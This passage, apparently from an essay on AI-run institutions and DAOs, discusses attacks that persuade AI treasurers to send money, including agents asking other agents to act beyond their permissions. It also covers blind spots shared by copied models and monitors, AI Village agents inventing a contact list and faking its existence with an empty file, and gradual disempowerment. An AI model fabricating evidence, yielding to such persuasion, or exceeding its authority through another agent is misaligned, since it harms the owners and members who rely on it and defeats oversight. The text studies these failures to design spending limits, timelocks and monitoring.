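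### Bought votes and persuasive messages

An institution that relies on judgement is open to persuasion. The reporters who emptied the vending machine at The Wall Street Journal only had to convince the AI running it, whereas the attackers at Beanstalk and BonkDAO needed votes, whether or not anyone believed them.

Persuading an AI treasurer can cost an attacker much less than buying votes. A vote buyer needs enough money to win, and the purchases may push up the price or alert other holders. Suppose one message in a thousand would get the treasurer to send a stranger money. Someone who sends 2,000 different messages has about an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Members can estimate what it would cost to buy a majority, but nobody can say how many messages it will take before one works.

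The attacker may not have to persuade the agent that controls the money. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent without permission to do something can ask another agent that has it. The second agent may comply, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. A customer could talk a help-desk agent into requesting a refund, and the payments agent might treat the request as an order from the company. To prevent this, the payments agent has to check the company's authorization each time instead of relying on what the help-desk agent tells it.

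People fall for tricks too, as when a bZx developer lost $55 million by opening a fraudulent attachment. Newer agents have also been harder to fool. Luna, for example, resisted a customer's attempt to bargain over a hoodie. Gullibility is therefore a weaker argument against AI staff than it was in 2025. But anyone with access to the same model can practise tricking it in private, while a con artist usually gets only a few chances with a human bookkeeper, who may also warn her colleagues.

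A spending limit in fixed code can protect a DAO against bought votes. It also protects against attempts to persuade an AI agent to send money, as long as the agent cannot change the limit. If an AI treasurer can send at most $5,000 a day, even the most persuasive attacker can get no more than that in a day. But somebody must be able to lift the limit for a legitimate expense, such as a $60,000 audit. That person then has residual control, and attackers will try to persuade them instead of the agent.

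### When the auditor is a copy of the clerk

Companies often have one employee approve a payment and another record it, partly to prevent theft and partly to catch mistakes. Copies of one model may have no private bank accounts in which to put stolen money, so preventing theft matters less. Patel sees the copies' similarity as an advantage, because a company whose managers are all copies of its best executive would not have employees working for their own ends.

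Copies are much worse at catching one another's mistakes, which is probably why Seymour Cash approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency. A study of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose wrong answers at random, they would agree only a third of the time. The 60 percent figure indicates that models share blind spots, though it does not measure how often both are wrong.

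Using models from different companies does not always keep one model's error from spreading to the others. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event at the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

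Human colleagues can also share blind spots, as the reviewers of The DAO's code did. A mixed group of models might do better than a group of like-minded experts, especially if each model answers before seeing the others' answers. An even better check is a fact that no model produced, such as a bank statement or a count of the boxes on the shelf. But someone has to collect those facts, and Luna's trouble with photographs of the shop floor suggests that AI staff can't always do it.

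### Delays, brakes and emergency councils

MakerDAO's auctions gave bidders ten minutes to respond, and many ended before anyone could intervene. AI agents can also act faster than people can read, so an AI-run institution might copy the timelocks and emergency councils that DAOs use as remedies.

A timelock helps only if people review the delayed transactions before they go through. Suppose an AI-run company makes 2,000 payments a day and holds each for 24 hours. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each can check 160 in an eight-hour day, or 8 percent. If the company holds only payments above $1,000, and there are 100 of those a day, she can check them all in five hours. But a thief could then take almost $50,000 in fifty payments of $999, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

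Reviewers get tired and start approving everything. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewers catch, and slowing the agents down when the reviewers have too much to read. Slowing the agents takes away some of the speed that made them attractive and delays urgent repairs.

An emergency council doesn't slow down ordinary business, but it usually acts after the first loss. Arbitrum's council froze the KelpDAO ether two days after the theft, which was quick for a vote among 12 people but would have been far too slow for MakerDAO's auctions. The arrangement also gave any nine of its members the power to take anyone's property. In an AI-run hospital or benefits office, a council with similar powers could mistakenly stop treatment or payments for thousands of people.

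A program that automatically halts the agents when losses pass a set level can act in time, but it will sometimes halt honest business, and an attacker might trigger it. Stopping one agent may not be enough, because any agents it has started can keep running unless the shutdown reaches them too.

Another AI could watch for trouble and respond as fast as the agents it monitors. This is the best answer to the argument from speed, but a monitor built on the same model may fail to flag mistakes that it would make itself. It would be safer if the monitor could only pause activity, and people had to decide whether to restart it or seize anything. This would also limit the harm if an attacker fooled the monitor.

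### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The arguments so far concern failures, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns about what could happen if AI staff did their work well. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because people supply labour that these systems can't function without. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for work. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that gives them influence as customers, and employers would no longer have to worry about strikes.

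The argument about states is similar. A government needs taxpayers, and it also needs soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-run state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. The state could share out the profits of AI companies, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

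Some of the earlier cases fit this account. Ethereum's developers could not carry out the 2016 hard fork without miners and users, some of whom refused. MakerDAO repaired the backing of Dai, whose holders could have sold it and left, but refused to compensate borrowers who had already lost their ether. This case fits imperfectly, because MakerDAO also needed future borrowers, whom the refusal might have put off. On a smaller scale, the baristas in Stockholm could tell Mona that eggs would explode in the oven, which Mona would have had to learn by trial in a café without staff.

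AI staff might also refuse bad orders. Claudius would not sell harmful substances, and a model trained to obey the law might be a more reliable official than a frightened human. But a government that wants obedience can switch to another model or retrain the one it has, which is much easier than replacing an army of people who refuse to shoot.

#### Would automated firms win?

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, with companies that insist on close human supervision losing to those that don't. Patel's essay explains how such an advantage might arise:

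1. A company that has trained one excellent AI engineer or manager can copy it as often as it can pay for the computing.
2. The copies can pass on everything they learn to a central AI, without years of teaching.
3. A successful team, or even a whole company, can be duplicated for a new market. Human companies can't do this, because nobody can copy their people.
4. Since coordination inside the company becomes cheap, it has less reason to buy from others and grows larger.

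Patel does not think one company would necessarily take over everything. A very large company can lose touch with what customers want, and this would still show up in its profits and losses. He says he is only "25% sure" that his picture is roughly right, and he is describing future systems that can do almost anything a person can.

The companies in the earlier sections are a poor test of his argument, because their agents could not do nearly that much. But they do suggest a limit on what copying can achieve, since it multiplies an agent's mistakes as well as its skills. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents sent thousands of emails and attracted hardly any visitors. A thousand more copies would have sent many more emails without necessarily finding anyone who wanted the product.

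A reader replied to Patel that a company which replaces its engineers also removes customers from the economy, so automated firms would eventually run out of buyers. Losing those customers might slow the firms down, but they would run out of buyers only if buyers had to be people. Kulveit and colleagues fear an economy in which AI-run companies mostly supply one another, where losing human customers would not stop growth.

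Competition may also favour supervision where mistakes are expensive. A bank that lets AI agents lend without checks may grow faster for a few years and then fail, and insurers or customers may pay more for a bank that employs people to check. A law requiring every bank to supervise its AI agents would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies will use their new wealth to lobby against such laws, and that countries will hesitate to slow down their own firms.

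#### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that could stop it, such as protest, political conflict and changes of attitude. People act on what they expect, just as a rumour can cause a bank run, so fear of AI could change politics long before AI could run a state. He calls such a political break a social singularity.

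The objection is good, but it slightly overstates what is missing. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organize, and answer that resistance might fail because pressure in one area, such as the economy, would weaken people's defences in others. Jedlička gives reasons why resistance might not fail, mostly from the history of earlier technologies, though he says these comparisons are only suggestive. Outsiders did resist in some of the small cases, for instance when LinkedIn removed HurumoAI's agents. But LinkedIn had its own reasons to ban automated accounts, and people who depend on an AI-run institution for their income may find it harder to resist.

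Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. One of their more practical proposals is to measure it by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Andon Labs and Anthropic could already publish such figures for their shops.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the DAOs in the earlier sections handled speculative money. They attracted thieves because they held large sums that anyone could move from anywhere, and many of their members wanted to resell their tokens at a profit. A housing cooperative run by AI would be less exposed to both problems. The shops and app companies, by contrast, were so small that their owners could cover every loss and switch the agent off at any time. None of the cases shows what happens when thousands of people depend on an AI-run institution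 that would be too harmful to switch off.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first office shop, is also several generations old. Failures of memory and arithmetic will probably become rarer, so they are weak evidence about institutions of the 2030s. The problems of ownership, speed and copying depend less on how capable the agents are.

Much of the evidence about AI-run businesses comes from sponsors, and both successes and amusing failures can help them sell something. Incident databases have a different bias. Reid and colleagues point out that they contain only harms that became public, so they miss the many small failures that companies find and fix internally. The databases also leave out institutions that worked. Over 13,000 DAOs existed by 2022, so a list of the most famous disasters can show how a DAO fails but can't be used to estimate how often DAOs fail.

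The general claims also differ in how well anyone has supported them:

| Claim | Support so far | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the rules decides when they run out | Observed in several DAOs and shops | An AI-run institution that got through a serious crisis without its owner's help |
| Models share blind spots | Measured by Kim and colleagues on test questions | Mixed teams of models that reliably catch one another's errors at work |
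| Responsibility can't be fully divided above a threshold | A claimed proof by Tibebu and Shemtaga, with one doubtful step, and simulations of the same model | A correction to the proof, or real systems that stay below the threshold |
| Open agent networks lack governance | Scored by Ruan on one network | A different checklist or an independent scorer with another result |
| Institutions stop serving people they don't need | Argued by Kulveit and colleagues, with oil states as a partial precedent | Highly automated institutions that stay responsive for years |
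| Fully automated firms outcompete others | Argued by Patel, who doubts it himself | Capable AI firms that lose to firms with human managers |
| Resistance will change the course of automation | Argued by Jedlička from historical comparisons | Rapid automation without serious opposition |
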